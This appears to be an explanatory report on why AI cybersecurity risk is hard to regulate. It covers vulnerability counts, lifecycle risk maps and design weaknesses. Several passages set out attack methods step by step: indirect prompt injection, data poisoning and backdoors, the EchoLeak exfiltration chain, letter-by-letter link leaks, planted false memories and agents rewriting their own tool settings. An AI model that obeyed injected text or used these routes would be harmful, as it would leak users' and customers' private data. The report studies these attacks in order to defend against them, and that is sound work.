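# Why regulating AI cybersecurity risk is hard: exploits across the AI lifecycle and the difficulty of responding to them

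## What is a cybersecurity risk to an AI system?

A cybersecurity risk to an AI system is the possibility that someone will use a weakness in the system to get at its data, change its behaviour or stop it working. The size of the risk depends on how exposed the system is and how bad the result would be. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines risk in roughly this way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The idea applies to AI with little change from ordinary computer security, because an AI system is software and needs the same servers, passwords and databases as other software. But much of its behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written code, so attackers can target the data as well.

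### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a furniture retailer gives its customer service staff an AI assistant. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up the sender in the company's customer records, drafts a reply and can send it.

This invented system is built around a model, in this case a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text a piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that turn input into output. Training software sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits a large body of examples, the training data. According to NIST, models of this kind are usually trained first on text from across the internet, then go through a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, that adapts them to a purpose or curbs unwanted output. The finished weights are a file. Some companies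 keep that file secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and modify.

The retailer tells the model what it wants through a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before each request. The prompt might tell the model to help staff answer customers, be polite and never disclose payment details. It is written in plain language and influences the model's output, but it does not enforce restrictions the way a database permission does.

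On its own, a model only produces text, but tools let it do more. For example, when a task requires a customer's record, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the reply is ready. A system that acts through tools like this is called an agent.

Several organisations are usually involved in building and running such a product. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy it in an organisation's infrastructure or maintain it there. The laboratory that trained the retailer's model and the software firm that built the assistant around it are therefore both developers, and the retailer is the operator. If the retailer fine-tunes the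 model on its own past correspondence, it is also a developer. The EU's AI Act makes roughly the same distinction between "providers" and "deployers", but an operator that changes a system can become a provider under the Act.

According to NIST, this spread of work is more common with generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) than with older predictive systems. It complicates security because each organization knows only part of the system. In the example, the laboratory knows what the model learned from, and the retailer knows which mailboxes and records the assistant can open.

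### Vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The retailer's assistant has at least two. Its login to the customer database gives it access to every record, although each reply requires only one. The model also receives both the retailer's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart.

An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. Here, an attacker could send an email that starts with a complaint about a wobbly table and, further down, instructs the assistant to fetch the addresses of the last fifty customers and include them in its reply. Using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is indirect prompt injection when, as here, the text is inside something the model reads on a user's behalf.

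If the email arrives and the assistant starts gathering addresses, the retailer has an incident, even if an employee notices the odd draft and deletes it. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines incidents to include events that harm a system "actually or potentially".

A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone builds an exploit for it, and a researcher can demonstrate an exploit without harming anyone. Counts of vulnerabilities, exploits and harmful incidents are therefore poor guides to one another.

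Even *vulnerability*, the first of these words, has no single official meaning. NIST's entry for it lists more than a dozen definitions from different publications. One covers only mistakes in computer software, while another covers any bug, weakness or exposure that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The difference matters for AI. The malicious email would work even if the retailer's programmers had written every line of code correctly. In that case, the assistant plainly has a vulnerability under the broad definition, but it is hard to say that it has one under the narrow definition.

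The attack surface is every point where an attacker can reach or influence a system. For the assistant, these points include the inbox (which anyone with an email address can reach), the window where staff type requests, the customer database, the connection to the laboratory's servers and any software packages the builders downloaded. They also include the web pages from which the laboratory gathered its training text, perhaps long before the retailer knew of the product.

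### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the harm from an attack by which of three properties it damages.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with permission to see it. The email that draws out fifty customers' addresses breaks it.

For ordinary data, integrity means that the data stay complete and unaltered. For AI systems, it also covers behaviour. According to NIST, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform badly at its intended job and to produce what the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster who knows where a developer collects training text could plant pages there that pair an unusual phrase with the approval of refunds. A model trained on those pages may recommend a refund whenever the phrase appears in a complaint, even though the retailer's own records are intact. Planting harmful examples in this way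 is called data poisoning, and hidden behaviour that is activated by a trigger is called a backdoor.

Availability means that people can use a system when they need it. An attacker could send the assistant a stream of messages, each worded to require as much computation as possible, until staff have to wait minutes for a draft. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model input, and doesn't need a password or any knowledge of how the model works internally.

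Attacks can also be grouped by technique. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and partners from 18 other countries, uses three groups. Poisoning alters the training data or the weights. Extraction recovers confidential material, such as training data or weights. Evasion alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. NIST's examples include doctored images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. A single technique can cause more than one kind of harm, and NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection under all three kinds.

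### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with AI

Discussions of "AI and cybersecurity" often conflate attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. A criminal who asks a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email is using AI to attack whoever opens the email. A criminal who plants instructions in an email to the retailer's assistant is attacking an AI system, and may not need AI to do it. These attacks call for different defences from different people. AI-written phishing is a problem for everyone with an inbox, while attacks on AI systems are a problem for those who build and run them. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile distinguishes "thwarting" AI-enabled attacks from "securing" AI systems, and treats the use of AI for defence as a third area.

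Some cases are hard to classify as either attacks on AI systems or attacks that use them. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, and people look for wording that gets around the refusals. NIST treats this as an attack on the model, with misuse as the attacker's goal, so one person may attack a model and then use it to attack someone else. People can also use AI to find flaws in AI software faster.

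If the assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date because the model is inaccurate, the retailer has a reliability problem rather than a security problem, because nobody has attacked the system. NIST leaves such failures out of its taxonomy. The same inaccuracy becomes a security problem once somebody learns to trigger it at will.

### The four stages and the 2024 map

Weaknesses enter an AI system at different stages of its lifecycle, and security guidance usually follows those stages. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in May 2024, is a useful starting point, though now a historical one. The accountancy and consulting firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University prepared the assessment for the government. It divides the lifecycle into design, development, deployment and maintenance,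 and lists weaknesses under each.

During design, a team decides what the system is for, gathers data and chooses a model. At this stage, the retailer decided to let the assistant open every record. The design weaknesses on the researchers' list include poor threat modelling (failing to work out in advance who might attack and how) and choosing a model without checking its security.

During development, when the system is built, trained and tested, risks include unsafe components from outside suppliers, loose control over who can change the model or its data, and coding assistants that suggest insecure code.

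In deployment, the system is put into real use and outsiders can interact with it. Weaknesses at this stage include poorly protected interfaces between programs, misconfigured cloud services and vulnerability to "model stealing", in which an attacker builds a working copy of a model.

Maintenance covers monitoring, retraining and repair after release. Risks at this stage include late security updates, sparse logs, malicious insiders and a gradual decline in the model's performance as its training data becomes outdated.

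The researchers also gave each entry a label. A weakness that arises only because AI is present counts as AI-only, one that would exist without any AI counts as software-only, and the rest are shared. The tables hold 32 entries:

| Stage | AI-only | Shared | Software-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Development | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Deployment | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
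| All stages | 11 | 15 | 6 | 32 |

So about two thirds of the entries are wholly or partly familiar software problems. ANSSI and its partners also say that AI systems face the same threats as any other information system, plus threats specific to AI. For example, a retailer that neglects its passwords has an insecure assistant even if the model behaves well.

The exact figures deserve less trust. Some labels seem inconsistent with the researchers' own rule. Insider threats are marked as AI-only, although employees were stealing data long before machine learning. The theft of a system prompt is marked as shared, although only a system with a model has one. Poor logging appears twice, under design and under maintenance. Inadequate input checking also appears twice, once for commands inserted into a database query and once for commands inserted into a model's input. The second is listed under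 development, though an attacker would normally exploit it after release. An entry's stage is therefore a rough guide to where a weakness belongs, but a poor guide to when an attack will come.

The division into stages is a convention, and standards differ on it. ETSI adds a fifth stage, end of life, for the safe disposal of models and data, and notes that an international standard on AI terminology treats design and development as a single stage.

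### How the researchers built the map, and what they left out

The map is based on two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed academic work. The researchers followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for searching, screening and combining studies, and each review team checked the other's choice of sources. They included only English-language material published up to 10 February 2024, with no earliest date. They supplemented the reviews with interviews with five organisations and two academic experts, and with a list of case studies.

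Their survey covered 72 risk assessments and 28 publications on the work of government and industry bodies. The researchers judged that none of these gave a comprehensive account of AI-specific risks at every stage, so they set out to provide one. But the survey covered the stages unevenly, with 22 studies on collecting and preparing data and only seven on distribution and maintenance. The short list of maintenance weaknesses may therefore reflect what academics had chosen to study more than how safe systems are after release.

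The researchers acknowledged other limits. They had few real-world cases, and they chose not to rank the weaknesses because any order would have been subjective and no earlier research supported one. The list therefore does not help a reader who can afford to fix only three of the 32 weaknesses decide which three to fix. The 12 entries under design also do not mean that design is the most dangerous stage.

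They also assessed each weakness by itself and did not consider how one might lead to another or persist from stage to stage. This is probably the more serious omission, because attacks tend to combine weaknesses. The retailer loses its fifty addresses because nobody at the design stage considered a hostile email, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content, and because the assistant's login gives it access to too many records. A list of separate weaknesses cannot show that narrowing the login would limit the loss to one customer's record, even if the model were just as easy to trick.

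The map also became outdated quickly. None of its eight deployment entries covers what an agent may do with its tools, which is the retailer's main exposure. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024), published by the UK government in the same month as the assessment, opened a 12-week consultation on a code of practice and a possible global standard. Anyone drafting such rules has to account for a changing list of exploits. NIST describes effective attacks on machine learning as "rapidly evolving" across every phase of the lifecycle. It adds that most defences are based on experience of what seems to work, without mathematical guarantees, so a new technique can defeat them.

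Rules also depend on organisations being able to detect and respond to attacks. Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and repairing an incident, and learning from it. ANSSI and its partners argue that AI makes this harder because most models are opaque and the root cause of a bad output is difficult to find. The retailer's records might show only an authorised assistant doing routine work, opening customer files and then answering an email.

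## Is the list of exploits really growing?

Nobody keeps a full list of exploits against AI systems. The closest substitute is the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and AI products account for more of it each year. The organisations that count these AI entries agree that the number is growing, but their growth figures range from 35% in a year to tenfold in six months. Attackers use only a small share of the flaws in the catalogue, and some of the most important weaknesses of AI systems are never listed there.

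### How a flaw gets a CVE record

Each entry in the catalogue is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a set time, often 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue records, assigns the flaw a number and publishes a short description with the product and affected versions. The authority is typically the product's maker or an outside security research organisation, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that the research group Epoch AI built on the catalogue.

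For example, CVE-2026-33017 is the record for a code injection flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents by dragging blocks around a screen. Code injection lets an attacker make a program run code the attacker has chosen. The security company Expel lists version 1.9.0 as the fix, so a business that runs Langflow can check its version number and update. CVE records suit this kind of flaw because it is in a named product with numbered versions that customers install themselves.

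Much of the retailer's email assistant is different because its model runs on the laboratory's servers, so the retailer has no version to update. If a researcher finds wording that makes the model ignore its system prompt, the laboratory may retrain the model or add a filter without telling anyone. Cloud providers treat ordinary bugs similarly. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that they often fix flaws AI has found in their running services without requesting a CVE record.

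The malicious email is even harder to record. It exploits a weakness that language models share, so the same email might fool assistants from a dozen firms, and there is no single faulty product to name. If the email also helped an attacker reach a programming error in one of those assistants, a record might appear, but it would probably describe that error rather than the shared weakness. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to text-processing software. The public advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but the label doesn't show that an attack would reach the faulty code through prompt templates and text that the model generates.

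The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, lists gaps in how records identify products and how authorities assign those records in its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue records for the flaws they discover, because existing procedures were not designed for so many discoveries. That may help with the volume of flaws that AI finds, but recording the weaknesses of models is a separate problem.

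### Catalogues of techniques

Other catalogues list methods of attack. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, also publishes ATLAS, which collects the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes several top-ten lists of risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection. It also includes data and model poisoning, "excessive agency" (giving a model more autonomy or wider permissions than it needs) and "unbounded consumption", which covers floods of resource-intensive requests like those that could slow the retailer's assistant. Another entry, misinformation, covers wrong answers that look credible, whether or not an attacker caused them.

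Each entry in these lists describes a technique, while a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product. Prompt injection is a single technique however many products it works on, but one badly written product may have fifty CVE records for variations on the same mistake. A catalogue of techniques grows when someone describes a new method or splits an old one in two. OWASP's list is limited to ten entries by design, so its length can't show whether the number of techniques is growing.

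### Why the counts disagree

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024. The researchers searched about 330,000 CVE records by keyword, then used a language model to check the matches and sort them into eight overlapping categories. The largest category, which covers graphics processors, other AI hardware and their drivers, accounts for 51.4% of the AI-related records from 2018 to 2025. Graphics processors train language models, but they also run video games, so it is debatable whether a bug in a graphics driver is an AI vulnerability.

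Kaspersky, another security company, recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, according to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. That implies about 94 in the earlier quarter, while TrendAI's total for 2025 averages more than 530 a quarter.

Both companies can be right. Kaspersky's category is "LLMs, AI tools and plugins", which doesn't obviously include chips or drivers. In TrendAI's data, hardware flaws grew by only 21.6% in 2025, while flaws in language-model tools rose from 419 to 756 and flaws in agents from 74 to 263. Without hardware, TrendAI's count would therefore have grown faster than the overall 34.6%. Kaspersky's comparison also runs into 2026, when CVE records of all kinds increased. Epoch AI's monthly figures show a 60% rise, from 12,676 records in the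 last quarter of 2025 to 20,288 in the second quarter of 2026. If flaws in AI tools had grown at the same rate, Kaspersky would have found about 150. The rest of the increase comes from something particular to AI tools or to how Kaspersky labels them.

TrendAI's figures support the fairly modest claim that AI-related records grew about twice as fast as the catalogue as a whole in 2025, with their share of it rising from 3.87% to 4.42%. Kaspersky's figures support the claim that language-model tools were getting far more records by mid-2026 than a few months before. They do not show that these tools had become ten times as dangerous, because the number of critical flaws rose only about fivefold, to 119, and the critical share fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth. Both companies sell protection against the problem they are measuring, which is no reason to dismiss their counts but may affect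 which comparison they publicise.

A third count comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The group tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software over that period, and Markovic puts more than 1,500 of them in 2026. That leaves fewer than 576 for 2025, or little more than a quarter of TrendAI's figure for the same year. Monthly averages make the three easier to compare:

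| Count | What it covers | Period | Flaws | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues (TrendAI) | AI software, hardware and drivers | 2025 | 2,130 | 178 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | AI-related software | 2025 | under 576 | under 48 |
| Kaspersky, from EngineerIT | Language models, AI tools and plugins | October–December 2025 | about 94 | about 31 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | AI-related software | January–August 2026 | over 1,500 | over 187 |
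| Kaspersky, from EngineerIT | Language models, AI tools and plugins | April–June 2026 | 935 | 312 |

Kaspersky has the lowest average for 2025 and the highest for 2026. A narrow definition could explain the low 2025 figure but not the high 2026 one. Perhaps Kaspersky started to label more products as AI during those months, which would account for part of the tenfold rise. EngineerIT doesn't describe a method that would show whether this happened.

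Academic work adds to the disagreement. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and judged roughly 2,000 of them (1.57%) relevant to AI. TrendAI's share is higher, at 2.8% for 2021 to 2024, even without its record year. Even a single company's counts can be inconsistent. Expel, which tracks more than 1,250 CVE records from 50 AI vendors, attributes 82 records to the agent-building library LangChain in one place and 55 in another.

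Following one count over time is therefore safer than comparing two. In Google's count, the monthly average for AI software in the first eight months of 2026 was nearly four times the 2025 average, and possibly more. Epoch AI's figures show that total CVE records grew by a factor of about 1.8 over the same period. AI software's share of the catalogue therefore more than doubled, although it remained small.

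### What is driving the growth

The list is growing partly because there are more AI products to find flaws in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, barely appeared in the catalogue before 2025. Girnus and colleagues attribute 102 records to MCP servers, 95 of them from 2025. None of the counts is adjusted for the number of products on the market, so they can't show whether the average AI product has become less secure.

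Products also have more parts than they used to. A simple chatbot needs little more than a web page and a connection to a model. An agent like the retailer's may add an orchestration framework (software that passes work between the model and its tools), a gateway that routes requests to different models, and connectors for email and databases. According to Markovic, half of the AI-software flaws that Google tracked in 2026 affect orchestration frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise, and another 212 are in software that runs models and serves their output. Counting records may understate this growth, because a flaw in a shared component gets one record even if a thousand products contain it.

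Some of the increase comes from people looking harder. TrendAI's annual count jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its free library for building models, and found flaws that were already there. Something similar may now be happening on a larger scale. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that CVE records from January to October 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. GitHub, which hosts much open-source software and issues CVE records for it, had increased its output of records by 476% by May 2026. A GitHub employee quoted in *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) said that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume.

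Many of those newcomers probably had help from AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of more people looking from the effect of better tools. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 records from January to October 2026 that list an AI system as the discoverer, compared with 268 for 2025. This is less than 3% of all records, but it is a minimum because most records don't list a tool. They also found that records issued by companies for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from outside researchers and bug bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Companies have always had access to their own code, so a sudden rise in what they find suggests that they have changed how they search.

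The timing of the increase also suggests that AI tools contributed to it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities without human help, and gave selected partners access to it. By July, a group of 21 major software organisations was publishing about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws a month, around five times the record before the announcement. Epoch AI, which compiled these figures, cautions that greater interest in bug-hunting may explain part of the increase.

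Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* argues that vulnerability counts were already accelerating before these tools arrived. The monthly total rose from 1,986 in January 2022 to 4,249 in January 2025. Some of that increase came from a change in record-keeping. The Linux project began issuing its own CVE records in February 2024 and then numbered thousands of bug fixes it had carried over to older versions. But the earlier trend is much too slow to explain 2026, when the catalogue grew by 106,057 records from January to November, compared with 42,369 in the same months of 2025.

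Nearly all of this evidence concerns software in general. AI products are mostly ordinary software, so the same tools can search them for flaws, but nobody has worked out how many of the flaws in AI products were found by other AI systems. AI software's share of the catalogue more than doubled on Google's count. AI discovery would not have changed that share if it affected all software equally, so AI products must also have increased in number or complexity, or attracted more than their share of attention.

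### What kinds of flaw are on the list

Most of the flaws are kinds that programmers have known about for years. Shifat and colleagues found 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that matched terms connected with language models. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), which is loading a data file in a way that lets it run code. They found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. TrendAI's data look much the same, with cross-site scripting, an old web flaw, at the top of the list.

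The researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand with OWASP's categories. Supply chain risks were the most common at 44%, followed by excessive agency at 20% and prompt injection at 18%, and 37 advisories needed more than one label. A flaw can therefore be both a routine injection bug in the code and a case of excessive agency in the design. A programmer can use the first description to find the line to fix, but an operator wouldn't learn from it that the agent had permission to do too much. GitHub's advisories have no field to show whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to work that out by reading them.

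Maugeri found a similar result in the wider catalogue. Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain made up 1.05% of all records in the study, about twice the 0.52% for attacks on the models themselves.

These results partly reflect how the data is collected. An advisory tells people which version of a package to replace, so a weakness that isn't in a package rarely gets one. Maugeri also found that several types of attack in NIST's taxonomy were under-represented among CVE records. The studies are good evidence that ordinary secure programming would prevent many of the recorded flaws in AI products, but weak evidence that attacks on the models themselves are rare. A regulator who used the catalogue to measure AI risk would miss the same kinds of weakness.

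### How many of the flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of real-world exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those six months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and it fell because more records were published, not because exploitation declined. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of new records rose by 45%. The 1.4% figure is not the chance that a given vulnerability will eventually be exploited, since some of the 495 had been public for years and some of those published in 2026 will be exploited later.

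Exploitation rates depend on definitions as much as the counts do. Google's rate for flaws disclosed in 2026 is 0.23%. Expel's rate for AI products is 4.2%, but it counts demonstration code and statistical predictions of risk as "exploit evidence" alongside actual attacks. Absolute numbers are also rising in Google's data, which recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

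Of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws, 28 were in AI products, including Langflow, Flowise, the model-running tool Ollama and the agent OpenClaw. That is 5.7% of the total, a little above the 4.42% share of the catalogue that TrendAI gave to AI in 2025. Attackers therefore seem to go after AI products at least as readily as other software, although 28 is a small number and the two companies may not draw the boundary of AI in the same place. (VulnCheck also gives a figure of 1.3%, or 14 out of 1,061, but this is for flaws that people found with AI, in any kind of software.)

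VulnCheck watched attackers use ten of the 28 flaws against its own decoy machines. On Langflow, the attackers collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. They used two Langflow flaws, neither of which was on CISA's official list of exploited vulnerabilities when VulnCheck published its findings.

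The UK assessment had few real-world cases to draw on in 2024 and listed 23 case studies. Comparing that total with VulnCheck's 28 entries does not give a growth rate, because a case study can describe a laboratory demonstration and one intruder can use several flaws. But all 28 entries come from a single half-year and rest on evidence that somebody used the flaw in the wild. VulnCheck's count covers only flaws in the CVE catalogue, so it would miss an attack like the malicious email to the retailer unless somebody had already assigned a CVE number to the underlying weakness.

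## Which weaknesses are built in at the design stage?

Before anyone wrote code, the designers of the retailer's assistant made two choices that left it vulnerable to the malicious email. They chose a language model to read messages from strangers, and nobody knows how to protect such a model completely against prompt injection. They also decided what the model could access, which determines how much damage a successful injection can do.

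### Why models confuse instructions with data

When an employee asks for a reply, the assistant's software joins the system prompt, the employee's request, the customer's email and any records it has looked up into one sequence of text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them all to the model. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats this until the reply is finished.

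Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model less likely to obey commands between them, but nothing in the model's computation prevents it from doing so. Keeping the email separate from the instructions is also hard, because the model has to read them together to write a sensible reply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) identifies this deliberate combination of instructions and data as the architectural difficulty behind indirect prompt injection.

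Databases once had a problem that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command that the database runs. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with gaps and supplies the user's text separately. The database treats the text that fills the gaps as a value, even if it looks like a command.

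David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions and highlighting which text is data are both attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, and that language models may be a poor choice for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also admitted that month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

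This argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out a future model that can keep instructions and data apart. Researchers are trying to build that separation into the model itself. *PIPES* (2026) describes one such method, ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different internal representations.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because an attacker can also supply false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that disguise malicious data as data the agent trusts, such as a tool's output or a label showing where a message came from. An email to the retailer could include text formatted like a database result that gives the attacker's address as the customer's. This text contains no command for a model to ignore. The researchers used this approach to trigger unwanted clicks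 in browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, and to run code through coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

### How access turns an injection into a leak

An injected instruction can do harm only through what the model is connected to. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the model collect the private data and send it away. The retailer's assistant has all three. If it had access only to the public product catalogue, the same email might produce a silly reply but could not reveal anyone's address.

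EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails and documents and adding them to the model's input. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) traces how a single email could get confidential information out of Copilot.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded subtly enough to get past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. When Copilot later retrieves the email along with confidential material, the instructions lead the model to put some of that material into the web address of a link. Copilot's filter for suspicious links misses this one because it uses a less common format.

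The employee would still have to click the link, so the attacker makes the address point to an image, which the browser tries to load automatically. Browser rules restrict which sites Copilot's images can come from, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams address that the rules allow. The request carries the confidential text to the attacker's server.

The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but that there was no evidence anyone had used it maliciously.

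Only the classifier had to interpret the email's meaning. The link filter and the image rules were ordinary web code, and engineers can close gaps in that code without solving prompt injection. This is encouraging, but it requires them to find every route by which data could leave the system.

A leak from Anthropic's Claude in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to design a system that protects private data. Claude's chat service stores memories of past conversations and can open web pages. To stop attackers from having Claude leak private data by adding it to a web address, Anthropic had allowed it to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. But Willison (2026) recounts that the researcher Ayush Paul found Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul's site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled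 out the user's name, home city and employer by following them one at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages (Willison, 2026), which made it safer but less useful.

David C recommends a broader rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the retailer's assistant would lose access to other customers' records as soon as it opened a stranger's email. The email might still fool the model, but the model could not retrieve fifty addresses.

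### Tool connections and the findings of July 2026

Designers often give agents access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server provides a list of tools with plain-language descriptions, and the agent's software adds these to the model's input so that the model can choose among them. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of what the model reads as guidance. (Some operators also leave their servers open to the internet, but that is a deployment mistake.)

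Tool descriptions can change after a security team has approved them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors (ready-made links to services such as Slack and Dropbox) for about six weeks in May and June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). Their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's input. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24.

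PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and its study documents changes rather than attacks. Most of them are probably normal product development. But 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, and in some cases to send messages outside the company. A system that lacked one part of Willison's trifecta when a company approved it could gain that part later without a new review.

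Some agents can also change their own connections. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes another July case, in which researchers at the security company Intezer hid text one pixel high on a web page. When Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, read the page, it rewrote its own MCP settings, which determine what it can connect to, and started a server that the attacker controlled. Amazon has fixed the flaw. The design mistake was to let an agent that reads untrusted pages edit those settings.

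*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups the connector study with other findings that research teams published over about ten days in July, and argues that they all had the same underlying flaw. In one of them, the security company Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a web browser. It found that a different browser extension could start any of nine preset tasks by faking a mouse click. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user has to approve the task by default, but gets no prompt if "Act without asking" is turned on. Manifold reported the problem in May, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed it in the extension's code and found it still unfixed on 14 July. The missing check would take one line of ordinary code. Anthropic had earlier limited outside callers to the nine tasks, which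 at least prevented other extensions from giving Claude any instruction they liked.

Agents that keep a memory between conversations can also be attacked by planting a false memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with a single email. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, didn't mention it in its reply and behaved differently in a later session as a result. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6.

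Simple handwritten requests to silently save something never worked on either model. A language model wrote the successful emails, after the researchers trained it for this purpose on a local imitation of the target agents. When the user's request also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, however, full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually revealed that it had done so.

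Constantin's idea of a single shared flaw is only partly right. Prompt injection explains the memory attack, but the extension's code accepted the forged click as genuine before the model had read anything, and Manifold got the same result with different models. In both cases, the agent used the user's authority to act for someone else, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. Programmers can correct this in ordinary software, as the one-line fix for the forged click shows, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

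### How well defences hold up against a determined attacker

Most proposed defences try to stop the model from following the injected text. Their developers usually test them against a fixed set of known attacks, and often report that almost none succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

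In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote attack text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. In one variant, the program kept the most successful texts and had a language model alter them. Another used reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks by adjusting the attacking model's weights. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

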